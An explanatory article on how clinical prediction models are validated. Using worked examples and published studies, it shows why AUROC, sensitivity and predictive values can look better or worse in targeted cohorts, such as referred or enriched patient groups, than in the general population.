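# Why a clinical risk model can look more accurate in a targeted group of patients than in the general population

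## What does it mean to validate a clinical risk model?

A clinical risk model is a formula or machine-learning system that uses data about a patient to estimate the probability of a medical outcome. The data, called predictors, can be anything a clinic records, such as age, blood pressure, symptoms, laboratory values or scans. A diagnostic model estimates the chance that the patient has a condition now, while a prognostic model estimates the chance that something will happen later. Doctors use the probability to decide whom to refer, test or treat. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) report more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease alone. They add that very few models of any kind reach routine practice, largely because nobody has tested them properly in the patients who would need them.

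Validating a risk model means comparing its predictions with what happened to real patients. The result depends on both the model and the patients, so a model can score higher in a selected group than in the general population without being a better model for that group.

### From data to probability

Many risk models are logistic regressions. Each predictor x has a weight β, and the model adds up the weighted predictors and converts the sum into a probability p:

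LP = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−LP))

The sum LP is the linear predictor, the model's score on the log-odds scale. A linear predictor of 0 gives a probability of 50%, −2.2 gives about 10%, and −4.6 about 1%. Neural networks calculate probabilities in a way that is harder to interpret, but the same tests apply.

### What researchers must fix before the test

A predicted probability means little unless we know which patients it applies to, what outcome it predicts, and over what period. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (Alpers and Westphal, 2026) gives an example using data from a stroke trial. The patients have suspected ischaemic stroke (a blocked artery in the brain), with symptoms that began less than 48 hours earlier. The prediction is made when they enter the trial, so the model may use only what doctors knew by then.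 The outcome is death, and the horizon, the period within which it must occur to count, is 14 days after the prediction.

Mistakes in any of these choices can go unnoticed. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that if surgeons will consult a model before an operation to predict death within 28 days after it, the model must not use anything recorded during the operation. Studies can also measure the same outcome differently. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) describe a review of 27 studies of models for delirium. Some studies used structured questionnaires to identify delirium, while others relied on old patient charts. They also differed in whether they checked once a day or more often. As a result, the share of patients recorded as having delirium varied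 widely.

When the probability has to trigger an action, researchers must also choose a cut-off, the score at or above which the model flags a patient. The ADNEX model, for example, estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and doctors often use a cut-off of 10% to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. According to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), that cut-off means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a woman who has cancer. Clinicians from different countries named cut-offs from 5% to 40%. The choice is a medical judgement, and researchers should make it before they see the results.

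Under the reporting checklist in Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), *TRIPOD+AI statement*, authors should state the target population (all the patients in whom doctors would use the model), the setting, the outcome and the horizon. *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings* cites a review in which 23 of 50 studies did not describe the target population.

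### Ranking patients: the AUROC

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients with the outcome above those without it. The usual measure is the AUROC, which for yes-or-no outcomes equals the c-statistic. Take one patient with the outcome and one without, both at random. The AUROC is the probability that the first has the higher score, with ties counting one half:

AUROC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀)

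Here S₁ is the score of the patient with the outcome and S₀ is the score of the patient without it. Random guessing gives a value of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a model gives scores of 60% and 20% to two patients with the outcome, and 30%, 10% and 5% to three without it. There are six pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without. The model orders five correctly and one incorrectly (20% against 30%), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) applies the same calculation to a human reader's five-point ratings of brain scans from 109 patients. The 51 abnormal and 58 normal cases made 2,958 pairs, and the AUROC was 0.893.

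No single AUROC value marks a good model. Riley and colleagues note that 0.8 may count as high where strong predictors exist, and 0.6 may where prediction is hard. The AUROC also depends on the mix of patients in the cohort, the defined group in whom researchers develop or test the model.

### Flagging patients: sensitivity, specificity and predictive values

Once there is a cut-off, every patient falls into one of four cells. The counts below are invented.

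| | Outcome | No outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags: 80/100, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it leaves unflagged: 810/900, or 90%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome: 80/170, or 47%.
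- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged patients who do not have it: 810/830, or 98%.

Sensitivity and specificity are proportions within the table's columns, which group patients by outcome, and nobody knows the outcome at the time of prediction. PPV and NPV are proportions within the rows, which group patients by whether the model flagged them, so they are closer to what a doctor seeing a patient wants to know. In this table, the model flags most of the cases, but more than half of its flags are false.

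In a study of ADNEX in 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour. At the 10% cut-off, the model flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer, and missed 20 cancers. Its sensitivity was therefore 95%, its specificity 64%, its PPV 72% and its NPV 94%.

Raising the cut-off lowers sensitivity and raises specificity, and lowering it does the opposite. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity at every possible cut-off. The area under this curve, the AUROC, therefore does not depend on choosing a single cut-off.

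### Getting the probabilities right: calibration

Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match the observed frequency of the outcome. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have or develop the outcome. The simplest check is to divide the observed number of cases by the expected number, which is the sum of the predicted probabilities. A ratio above 1 means the model underestimates risk on average.

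A second check looks at the spread of the predictions. Researchers fit a new logistic regression in the test cohort with the linear predictor as its only input:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × LP

The coefficient b is the calibration slope, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients. The constant a, estimated with b fixed at 1, is the calibration intercept. Its ideal value is 0, and a positive value again means the model underestimates risk.

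Good ranking does not guarantee any of this. For the 1,000 patients in the table, a model could give a 2% risk to each of the 100 who have the outcome and a 1% risk to each of the other 900. It would rank every patient with the outcome above every patient without it, so its AUROC would be a perfect 1. But its probabilities would add up to 11 cases when there were 100, and at a cut-off of 10% it would flag nobody. The AUROC does not reflect this error because it depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change ADNEX's AUROC.

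Milder versions of this occur in practice. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in the 894 women, but there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that other researchers had tested in two million British patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better than QRISK2 (an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771), so a comparison on AUROC alone would favour it. But it overestimated risk and would have led to overtreatment. At a cut-off of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, against 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2. To assess whether flagging patients does more good than harm, researchers use a separate measure, net benefit, which weighs true positives against the harm of false positives.

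### Internal and external validation

A model nearly always looks good in the data used to build it, because some of the patterns it fits are due to chance and do not recur in other patients. Statisticians call this overfitting. Collins and colleagues demonstrated it with data on 20,207 injured patients from the CRASH-2 trial. They built models to predict death in hospital from four real predictors and ten noise variables, using samples of 200 to 10,000 patients, and tested each model on the same sample used to build it. In small samples the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, compared with 0.815 in the full data.

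Internal validation corrects for this using the original data. In cross-validation, researchers divide the patients into groups, build the model on all groups but one, test it on the group left out, and repeat until each group has been left out once. In bootstrapping, they draw repeated random samples from the data, rebuild the model in each, and measure how much better it does in that sample than in the full dataset. They then subtract the average difference from the original model's score. The correction can matter a good deal. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) cites a model of muscle injury in elite footballers whose AUROC-type score fell from 0.64 to 0.59 after bootstrapping. Testing on a randomly held-back part of the data is also internal validation, even when researchers call that part "independent".

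External validation tests the finished model on patients whose data were not used to build it, usually from another period, hospital or country. It can assess reproducibility, which is whether the model still works in new patients of the same kind, or transportability, which is whether it works in patients of a different kind. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* describes the latter as "populations that are related to but different from" the original one. For example, T-MACS estimates the probability of a heart attack in people who come to an emergency department with chest pain. Researchers built it at one hospital in Manchester, and their test in other Manchester hospitals mostly assessed reproducibility. A later test in Australia and New Zealand assessed transportability, but its results would be of little use to a hospital in London.

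The difference between the two is a matter of degree, since no two hospitals see quite the same patients. In one study of women with ovarian tumours, the mean age at the nine largest centres ranged from 43 to 56. Sperrin and colleagues would therefore call a model "validated for" a particular population and setting, rather than just "validated". But when Alpers and Westphal searched the abstracts of 4,354 papers from 2025 that developed or validated clinical prediction models, only 13.9% described an attempt at external validation.

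### How a cohort becomes targeted

A targeted cohort includes only patients who share a particular feature. Researchers may select for that feature, or the only data they could get may come from patients who have it.

Referral is probably the easiest to overlook. Specialist hospitals see patients whom other doctors refer, and those patients differ from the ones who aren't referred. In one study, a model developed in specialist care severely overestimated risk in ordinary hospitals, where the outcome was less common even though patients were older and had more risk factors such as diabetes.

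Symptoms define other cohorts. T-MACS is for people with chest pain, so its accuracy in people without chest pain doesn't matter. A prior diagnosis can also define a cohort. PREDICT estimates five-year survival in women already diagnosed with early breast cancer. Age limits are common in research databases. UK Biobank, a large British database, recruited only people aged 40 to 69, so testing a model there doesn't show how well it would work in younger or older people.

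Finally, a cohort may contain only patients with a high score on a simpler test. Doctors who suspect a clot in the lung can work out the Wells score, a short checklist, at the bedside. If a hospital scans only the high scorers, a study of a model that reads those scans will include only high scorers. More than one of these filters can apply to the same cohort. For example, the women in the ADNEX study had an ovarian tumour, and their doctors had already decided to operate.

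### The puzzle

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues report a clear example in which researchers tested several models for diagnosing ovarian cancer at 17 centres in seven countries. In the specialist oncology centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% in the other centres. Every model had a higher AUROC in the oncology centres (0.90 to 0.95) than in the others (0.85 to 0.93). Since all the models did better in the oncology centres, the reason is probably something they shared, but there are several candidates.

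The referred women may have had more obvious cancers or benign tumours that were easier to recognise. Specialists may have read their scans more skilfully or confirmed the diagnosis in another way. Chance may also have produced some of the gap, since even Hanley and McNeil's figure of 0.893, from 109 patients, had a standard error of 0.032. Or the models may truly work better in referred women, because the same predictors are more informative about their tumours than about those of other patients.

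## Why does AUROC change when only the mix of patients changes?

One possible explanation for the ovarian cancer results was that the women in the oncology centres were different. A cohort's case mix is the distribution of patient characteristics, and therefore of risk, within it. Differences in case mix can change the AUROC even when a model predicts every patient's risk correctly. To isolate this effect, we can test such a model in several cohorts.

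### A perfect model in three cohorts

Suppose each patient has a true risk of 2%, 10% or 40%, and the model predicts that risk exactly. In a general population of 1,000 patients, 800 have a risk of 2%, 150 have a risk of 10% and 50 have a risk of 40%.

On average, 16 of the low-risk patients, 15 of the medium-risk patients and 20 of the high-risk patients will have the outcome. These 51 patients are the cases. The other 949 (784, 135 and 30) are the non-cases. Together they make 51 × 949 = 48,399 pairs of one case and one non-case:

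- High-risk cases outscore all low-risk and medium-risk non-cases, which gives 20 × (784 + 135) = 18,380 correct pairs.
- Medium-risk cases outscore all low-risk non-cases, which gives 15 × 784 = 11,760 more.
- Pairs from the same risk group are ties. There are 16 × 784 + 15 × 135 + 20 × 30 = 15,169 of them, and each counts one half.

AUROC = (18,380 + 11,760 + 15,169/2) / 48,399 = 0.779

In the remaining 3,090 pairs, the case has the lower score. This happens even though the predicted risks are correct, because some people with a 2% risk fall ill and most people with a 40% risk do not.

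Now suppose that family doctors refer only the medium-risk and high-risk patients to a hospital, and researchers test the model there. A second team wants plenty of high-risk patients in a small study, so it recruits all 50 of them, 50 of the medium-risk patients and 100 of the low-risk patients. The same counting gives these results:

| | General population | Referred cohort | Enriched cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
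| Patients at 2% / 10% / 40% | 800 / 150 / 50 | 0 / 150 / 50 | 100 / 50 / 50 |
| Cases | 51 | 35 | 27 |
| Non-cases | 949 | 165 | 173 |
| Pairs | 48,399 | 5,775 | 4,671 |
| Case scores higher | 30,140 | 2,700 | 3,350 |
| Tie | 15,169 | 2,625 | 1,021 |
| Case scores lower | 3,090 | 450 | 300 |
| Share with the outcome | 5.1% | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| AUROC | 0.779 | 0.695 | 0.826 |

Someone who saw only the last row might think that the model works badly in the hospital and very well in the enriched study. But the 200 referred patients are the same people as before, with the same predictions and the same outcomes. The hospital cohort simply lacks the 784 low-risk non-cases, who were easy to rank below a case from either of the other groups. (Sensitivity and predictive values at a fixed cut-off also differ between the three cohorts.)

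### Why spread matters

The count works for any calibrated model. Let wᵢ be the share of patients in risk group i, pᵢ their risk, and π the average risk in the cohort. Then

AUROC = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢpᵢ · wⱼ(1 − pⱼ) · h(i, j) / [π(1 − π)]

where h is 1 if pᵢ is greater than pⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 if pᵢ is smaller. The top line adds up the correctly ordered pairs, with ties worth half, and the bottom line counts all the pairs.

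There is a shorter form. Take two patients with risks p and q, where p is the higher. The chance that the first is a case and the second is not is p(1 − q), and the chance of the reverse is q(1 − p). The difference between these is just p − q. The AUROC therefore depends on D, the average gap in risk between two patients drawn at random:

AUROC = ½ + D / [4π(1 − π)]

In the general population, D is 0.054 and π(1 − π) is 0.048, which again gives an AUROC of 0.779. If everyone had the same risk, D would be 0 and the AUROC would be 0.5, no matter how accurately the model estimated that risk.

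AUROC depends on the size of the gap relative to π(1 − π). Two referred patients differ in risk by 11 percentage points on average, twice as much as two people in the general population, but the referred cohort has the lower AUROC because its π(1 − π) is three times as large. Log-odds are therefore a better scale than percentage points for comparing cohorts. Risks of 2%, 10% and 40% have log-odds of −3.9, −2.2 and −0.4, so the two steps between them are about equal. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* recommends comparing cohorts by the standard deviation of the linear predictor. This is 0.78 in the referred cohort, 0.92 in the general population and 1.44 in the enriched cohort, the same order as the AUROCs.

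When the linear predictor follows a normal distribution, its spread is all we need. Suppose it is normal among non-cases, with standard deviation s. If the model is calibrated, the ratio of cases to non-cases at each value of the linear predictor LP is e^LP. Multiplying a normal curve by e^LP moves it to the right by s² and leaves its width unchanged, so the cases also follow a normal curve, with a mean that is s² higher. The difference between a random case and a random non-case then has mean s² and standard deviation s√2, and the chance that it is positive is

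AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The AUROC is 0.70 when s is 0.75, 0.76 when s is 1 and 0.86 when s is 1.5.

Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derived a version of this formula for a single predictor, in which s is multiplied by the predictor's weight. In 1,600 simulated scenarios where the predictor was normally distributed in the whole cohort, the formula was very accurate up to AUROCs of 0.8 to 0.9. In data on 9,298 people hospitalized with a heart attack in Ontario, it gave an AUROC of 0.855 for a model that predicted death within 30 days from more than 30 variables, and the actual AUROC was 0.853. It was less accurate for age alone (0.790 against an actual 0.759), probably because age was further from a normal distribution.

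### Why prevalence alone does not

The formula Φ(s/√2) has no term for prevalence, the share of patients with the outcome. AUROC also doesn't consistently rise or fall with prevalence across the three cohorts. The general population has the lowest prevalence and the middle AUROC, while the referred cohort has the highest prevalence and the lowest AUROC.

We can also change only the prevalence. Suppose the general population had twice as many cases in each risk group (32, 30 and 40) and the same number of non-cases in each. Prevalence would rise from 5.1% to 9.7%. The numbers of correct, tied and incorrect pairs would all double, so the AUROC would still be 0.779. But calibration would be worse, because the model would still predict risks of 2%, 10% and 40% when the true risks were 4%, 18% and 57%.

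Prevalence rarely changes alone. A condition is usually more common among hospital patients than in the general population because doctors refer people with risk factors or symptoms, and that selection also changes the spread of risk. Studies therefore often find that AUROC and prevalence vary together, although prevalence may not cause the change in AUROC.

### Pairs within groups and pairs between groups

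Most targeted cohorts are subgroups of a larger population, so it helps to know how the AUROC of the whole relates to the AUROCs of its parts. Each case belongs to some group a and each non-case to some group b, which gives

AUROC = Σₐ Σ_b P(group a | case) · P(group b | non-case) · AUROC(a, b)

Here AUROC(a, b) is the probability that a random case from group a scores higher than a random non-case from group b, counting ties as half. When a and b are the same group, it is that group's own AUROC. When they differ, it is a cross-group AUROC, which Kallus and Zhou (2019) used in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* to check whether a score treats groups fairly. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) applies the same split to clinical machine learning.

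Suppose that everyone with a 2% risk in the general population is young, and everyone with a 10% or 40% risk is old. The 48,399 pairs then divide as follows:

| Case | Non-case | Pairs | Share of pairs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Young | 12,544 | 26% | 0.5 |
| Old | Old | 5,775 | 12% | 0.695 |
| Old | Young | 27,440 | 57% | 1 |
| Young | Old | 2,640 | 5% | 0 |

The weighted average is 0.779, which is higher than the AUROC in either age group. More than half of all pairs match an old case with a young non-case, and the model orders every one of them correctly. A study of only old people has none of these pairs. Restricting a cohort by a strong predictor usually lowers the AUROC in this way, because the predictor can no longer help to rank patients who all have similar values of it.

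A test of QRISK3 shows how large the effect can be in real data. QRISK3 is a model of ten-year cardiovascular risk that the health authorities in England and Wales recommend, and age is its strongest predictor. In *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK*, Livingstone, Guthrie and colleagues (2022) tested it in 494,865 women and 473,392 men aged 25 to 84. They used a version of the c-statistic for outcomes that occur over time, which has the same interpretation as AUROC.

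| Age | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | 0.863 | 0.832 |
| 25–44 | 0.765 | 0.740 |
| 45–64 | 0.708 | 0.679 |
| 65–74 | 0.641 | 0.606 |
| 75–84 | 0.613 | 0.590 |

QRISK3 and CRISK, the team's new model, both did worse in every age band than in the whole cohort. Restricting the analysis to the women who scored zero on an index of other serious illnesses, about 80% of them, had almost no effect on QRISK3's c-statistic, which was 0.861 in this group. These women still varied widely in age, so the model could still use age to predict their risk.

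Lost pairs may not explain all of the fall with age. Blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking may also predict risk less well at age 80 than at age 50, and we can't separate that effect from the effect of the narrower age range using the table.

*Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* notes that patients at one centre, such as a hospital, are more alike than patients from different centres. A model may therefore have a lower AUROC within each hospital than in the pooled data. AUROC can also differ between two large general populations, even when neither is targeted. *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* reports that QRISK3 had a c-statistic of 0.862 in women in England and 0.831 in women in the rest of the United Kingdom.

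### When targeting raises the AUROC

Selection can work the other way. Kundu, Mazumdar and Ferket (2017), in *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models*, simulated populations of 100,000 people in which two predictors determined the risk of a disease. They kept prevalence at 20% and changed other features one at a time. Their results and the arithmetic above suggest several situations in which a targeted cohort will have a higher AUROC than the general population:

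- The selection takes more patients from the extremes of risk. In the enriched cohort, the high-risk share rose from 5% to 25%, but half of the patients were still low-risk.
- The predictors vary more in the targeted group. When Kundu and colleagues tripled the standard deviation of one predictor, the AUROC rose from 0.660 to 0.795, although the effect of each unit of the predictor was the same.
- Risk factors occur together more often. When both predictors raised risk, increasing their correlation from −0.2 to 0.4 raised the AUROC from 0.639 to 0.676.
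- The model ranks patients well inside each group but puts the groups in the wrong order relative to each other. Restricting the test to one group then hides the error.
- The predictors have stronger effects in the targeted group. The model really does rank patients better there, so this is more than a change in case mix.

Correlation between predictors also affects the AUROC by changing how much risk varies between patients. If older people tend to have higher blood pressure, some patients score high on both and others score low on both, so total risk varies more and the AUROC rises. If the two factors are unrelated, their effects partly cancel out. When one predictor raised risk and the other lowered it, Kundu and colleagues found that the AUROC instead fell from 0.632 to 0.603 as the correlation rose from −0.1 to 0.4.

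Referral can change these correlations. Suppose doctors refer anyone who has at least one of two risk factors. A referred patient without the first must have the second, so the two become negatively correlated among referred patients even if they are unrelated in the population. If both factors raise risk, this negative correlation tends to reduce the spread of risk and lower the AUROC.

Good rankings within each group can hide poor rankings across groups. Suppose two clinics of equal size have equally ill patients, and the model has an AUROC of 0.80 in each. Laboratory results at clinic B are too high, which raises every score there by one standard deviation. Cases from B now outscore non-cases from A 94% of the time, but cases from A outscore non-cases from B only 55% of the time. With the same prevalence in both clinics, the pooled AUROC is the average of 0.80, 0.80, 0.94 and 0.55, or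 0.77. A study at either clinic alone would report 0.80. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) describes the same problem.

A higher AUROC in a new cohort doesn't prove that a model's weights are right for that cohort, because AUROC can also rise when the predictors are stronger there. Kundu and colleagues built a model in a population where one unit of either predictor multiplied the odds of disease by 1.5, and its AUROC there was 0.663. When they tested it in a population where one unit of one of the predictors multiplied the odds by 3, its AUROC was 0.770, close to the 0.789 of a model built in that second population.

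### Evidence from diabetes and emergency care

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of diabetes risk prediction models*, reviewed 97 models that predict who will develop type 2 diabetes. Some studies took anyone without diabetes. Others took only people with prediabetes, whose blood glucose is above normal but below the threshold for diabetes. In the data used to build the models, the pooled AUROC was 0.80 for 58 models in non-diabetic cohorts and 0.74 for 10 models in prediabetic cohorts. In internal validation the figures were 0.78 and 0.72. (The review's abstract compares 0.80 with 0.72, which mixes the two sets of results.)

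The lower AUROC in the prediabetic cohort is what we would expect from case mix. Fasting glucose was a predictor in 59% of the models, and a prediabetic cohort has a narrow range of glucose by definition. *Heterogeneity in coronary heart disease risk* shows how to invert Φ(s/√2) to estimate the spread of risk from a published AUROC. An AUROC of 0.80 corresponds to a spread of 1.19, and 0.74 to 0.91. If the models were calibrated and their scores roughly normal, a spread about a quarter smaller would be enough to explain the gap.

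That calculation shows only that case mix could be the explanation. The review pooled different models with different predictors, built in different countries over different periods, rather than testing one model in both kinds of cohort. Results also varied greatly within each pool. Li and colleagues judged 92% of the models to be at high risk of bias, mainly because of how researchers had handled missing data and validation. A single Indian cohort of 548 people supplied four of the prediabetes models. The QRISK3 study is better evidence because Livingstone and colleagues tested one model on one set of patients.

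*Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (Shafiq, Dang and colleagues, 2026) also tests a single model across groups of emergency patients. The model, PRISM, combines a medical language model with heart tracings, laboratory results and other records. It predicts the answers to 1,443 yes-or-no questions about each patient's diagnosis and future, such as whether the patient will die within 28 days. Its AUROC was 0.928 in patients under 40, 0.924 at ages 40 to 54, 0.897 at 55 to 69, 0.887 at 70 to 84 and 0.868 at 85 and over. The average for the whole test was 0.909, so testing PRISM only on younger adults would probably have given a higher AUROC than testing it on everyone.

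QRISK3, by contrast, did worse in every age band than overall. PRISM may differ because it has hundreds of inputs and depends less on age. Young emergency patients may also vary more in risk, if most are fairly well and a few are gravely ill.

Shafiq and colleagues note that the proportion of positive outcomes rose from 27% in the youngest band to 60% in the oldest as the AUROC fell. They call this consistent with differences in case mix but rightly do not claim that case mix was the cause. The proportions do not show how often the outcomes occur in patients, because the test kept every positive outcome and sampled an equal number of negatives for each question before some exclusions. The AUROC confidence intervals for the youngest and oldest bands overlap slightly, and only those for ages 40 to 54 and for 85 and over are clearly separate. PRISM's calibration error also rose, from 0.096 in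 the youngest band to 0.173 in the oldest. A change in case mix alone would not raise the calibration error of a perfectly calibrated model, so something else may have gone wrong in older patients.

### Do prognosis and diagnosis behave differently?

In the three-cohort example, only the number of each kind of patient changed, not their risk. The AUROC changed, but calibration stayed perfect. Doubling the cases left the AUROC at 0.779 but made the model miscalibrated. van Amsterdam (2025), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, argues that the first pattern is typical of prognosis and the second of diagnosis.

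A prognostic model usually predicts an effect from its causes, such as a future heart attack from age and diabetes. Two people with the same risk factors may therefore have the same risk in a diabetes clinic as in a family practice, even though the clinic has more patients with diabetes. If so, a model that was perfectly calibrated in the family practice stays so in the clinic, provided that the family practice also included the kinds of patients the clinic sees. This is because calibration depends only on the chance of the outcome given the predictors. The AUROC can still change because it depends on how the scores are distributed among cases and among non-cases, and those distributions change with the mix of patients.

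A diagnostic model usually infers a cause from its effects. For example, a stroke produces signs on a brain scan. A stroke centre sees more strokes than an ordinary hospital, but a stroke may look the same on a scan in both. If so, the scores of patients with strokes have the same distribution in both places, and so do the scores of patients without them. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC then stay the same. But the predicted probabilities become wrong, because the same scan now comes from a group in which stroke is more common.

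Some predictors are neither causes nor effects of the outcome. Yellow fingers are associated with lung cancer because smoking causes both. If one place has more smokers than another, calibration and AUROC may both differ between the two places.

van Amsterdam illustrates the argument with simulated screening, family practice and hospital settings. In the diagnostic version, prevalence is 20%, 33% and 50%, and the AUROC is 0.76 in all three. But a test result that means a 20% risk in screening means a 50% risk in hospital. In the prognostic version, the average risk is 9% in screening and 33% in both of the other settings, and the formula with D gives AUROCs of about 0.70, 0.65 and 0.61. The family practice and the hospital have the same prevalence and still differ in AUROC, because the hospital patients' risks are closer together.

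He adds that a model ranks patients better when their risks are less concentrated around 50%. Ranking can also be poor when risks are concentrated far from 50%. If every patient had a 2% risk, the AUROC would be 0.5.

To test the idea on real models, van Amsterdam used a public registry of cardiovascular prediction models. He took 1,170 external validations of 342 models and measured how far each AUROC had moved relative to the original model's advantage over chance:

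δ = (AUROC in the new cohort − AUROC in the original study) / (AUROC in the original study − 0.5)

For example, a fall in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.74 gives δ = −0.2. If the theory is right, δ should vary more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones. Its variance was 8.2 times as large for prognostic models (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1).

The ratio is large, but only 16 of the 1,170 validations were of diagnostic models, and these covered just 11 models, so a few unusual studies could have changed the result considerably. AUROCs also vary more by chance in small studies, so study size could explain part of the difference. The registry had no usable calibration figures, so half of the theory remained untested.

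Van Amsterdam acknowledges weaknesses in the theory. Few changes of setting affect only the predictors or only the disease. Many diagnostic models include causes of disease, such as age, alongside its effects, so classifying every diagnostic model as backwards prediction may be too crude. In reviews of diagnostic tests, sensitivity and specificity also vary with prevalence (the spectrum effect), which should not happen if cases and non-cases look the same everywhere. Even a prognostic model can lose its calibration if it omits an important risk factor that is more common in the new setting.

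Within those limits, a prognostic model's AUROC can be expected to differ in a new hospital under this framework. That difference may be no reason to refit the model, while poor calibration would be more worrying. Van Amsterdam also argues that finding both AUROC and calibration unchanged is less reassuring than finding only one unchanged, because two stable results suggest that the settings hardly differed. To estimate how much the AUROC should change, researchers can calculate the model-based c-statistic, which is the AUROC a model would have in a given cohort if its predicted probabilities were exactly right.

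The ovarian cancer results are hard to explain with the simple version of the theory. The models are diagnostic, so the higher prevalence of cancer in the oncology centres should not have changed their AUROCs, yet every model had a higher AUROC there. Unless this was chance, the specialists must have seen tumours that were easier to tell apart, or examined or classified them differently.

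## Why do sensitivity and predictive values change at the same cut-off?

The AUROC covers every possible cut-off, but a hospital that uses a model to decide which patients to refer or treat has to pick one. Studies report sensitivity, specificity, and positive and negative predictive values at that cut-off. All four can differ between cohorts even when the model and the cut-off are the same and every predicted probability is correct.

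### From sensitivity and specificity to predictive values

Write Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and π for prevalence. Of all the patients in a cohort, a share Se × π have the outcome and get a flag, and a share (1 − Sp) × (1 − π) get a flag without having it. PPV is the share of flags that are correct:

PPV = Se·π / [Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)]

The same reasoning for unflagged patients gives

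NPV = Sp(1 − π) / [Sp(1 − π) + (1 − Se)π]

By Bayes' rule, positive predictive value (PPV) depends on prevalence as well as on sensitivity and specificity. The model in the earlier table of 1,000 invented patients had a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and, at a prevalence of 10%, a PPV of 47%. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had the outcome, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the model would flag 8 of those 10 and 99 of the 990 patients without the outcome, so PPV would fall to 8/107, or 7.5%.

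| Prevalence | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 47% | 97.6% |
| 30% | 77% | 91.3% |

The calculation is easier in odds. A flag multiplies the odds of the outcome by the positive likelihood ratio, Se / (1 − Sp), which is 8 here. Odds of 1 to 99 become 8 to 99, and odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9. A targeted cohort with a higher prevalence will therefore have a higher PPV and a lower NPV, even if the model is no better at separating cases from non-cases in that cohort.

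This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes, and many clinicians learn that they do. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (2021), a tutorial, advises readers to treat them as "inherently stable", although it concedes in brackets that they can vary in practice. The three cohorts from the AUROC example show how wrong this assumption can be.

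### One cut-off, three cohorts

In that example, a perfect model assigned each patient a risk of 2%, 10% or 40%. The referred cohort had no low-risk patients, and the enriched cohort had an unusually large share of high-risk ones.

| | General population | Referred cohort | Enriched cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 5.1% | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| **Cut-off 40%** | | | |
| Flagged cases / all cases | 20 / 51 | 20 / 35 | 20 / 27 |
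| Flagged non-cases / all non-cases | 30 / 949 | 30 / 165 | 30 / 173 |
| Sensitivity | 39% | 57% | 74% |
| Specificity | 97% | 82% | 83% |
| PPV | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| NPV | 97% | 90% | 95% |
| **Cut-off 10%** | | | |
| Flagged cases / all cases | 35 / 51 | 35 / 35 | 25 / 27 |
| Flagged non-cases / all non-cases | 165 / 949 | 165 / 165 | 75 / 173 |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 100% | 93% |
| Specificity | 83% | 0% | 57% |
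| PPV | 17.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| NPV | 98% | – | 98% |

At the 40% cut-off, the model flags the same 50 people in every cohort, and 20 of them have the outcome. Sensitivity nearly doubles from the general population to the enriched cohort only because the enriched cohort has fewer cases below the cut-off. The model misses 31 cases in the general population, 15 in the referred cohort and 7 in the enriched cohort.

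Specificity falls for a similar reason. Every group has 30 false alarms, but the general population has 949 non-cases, most of them low-risk people whom the model would never flag. The referred and enriched cohorts have almost the same specificity because they happen to have similar numbers of non-cases, 165 and 173.

The PPV of a calibrated model is the average risk of the patients it flags. PPV stays at 40% at the higher cut-off because every flagged patient has a 40% risk. At the 10% cut-off, the model flags both medium-risk patients, with a 10% risk, and high-risk patients, with a 40% risk. The general population and the referred cohort both have three medium-risk patients for every high-risk one, so their PPV is the average of 10%, 10%, 10% and 40%, which is 17.5%. The enriched cohort has equal numbers of each, so its PPV is 25%.

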